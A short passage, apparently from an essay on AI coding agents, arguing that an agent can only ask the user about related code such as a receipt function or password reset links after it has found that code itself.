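Asking the user has a similar limit. Most users could say immediately whether receipts should change too, but they would never have raised the subject, so the agent has to find the receipt function before it can ask. A better request or a willing user can tell the agent what to do about a problem like the reset links, but only after the agent has noticed it.
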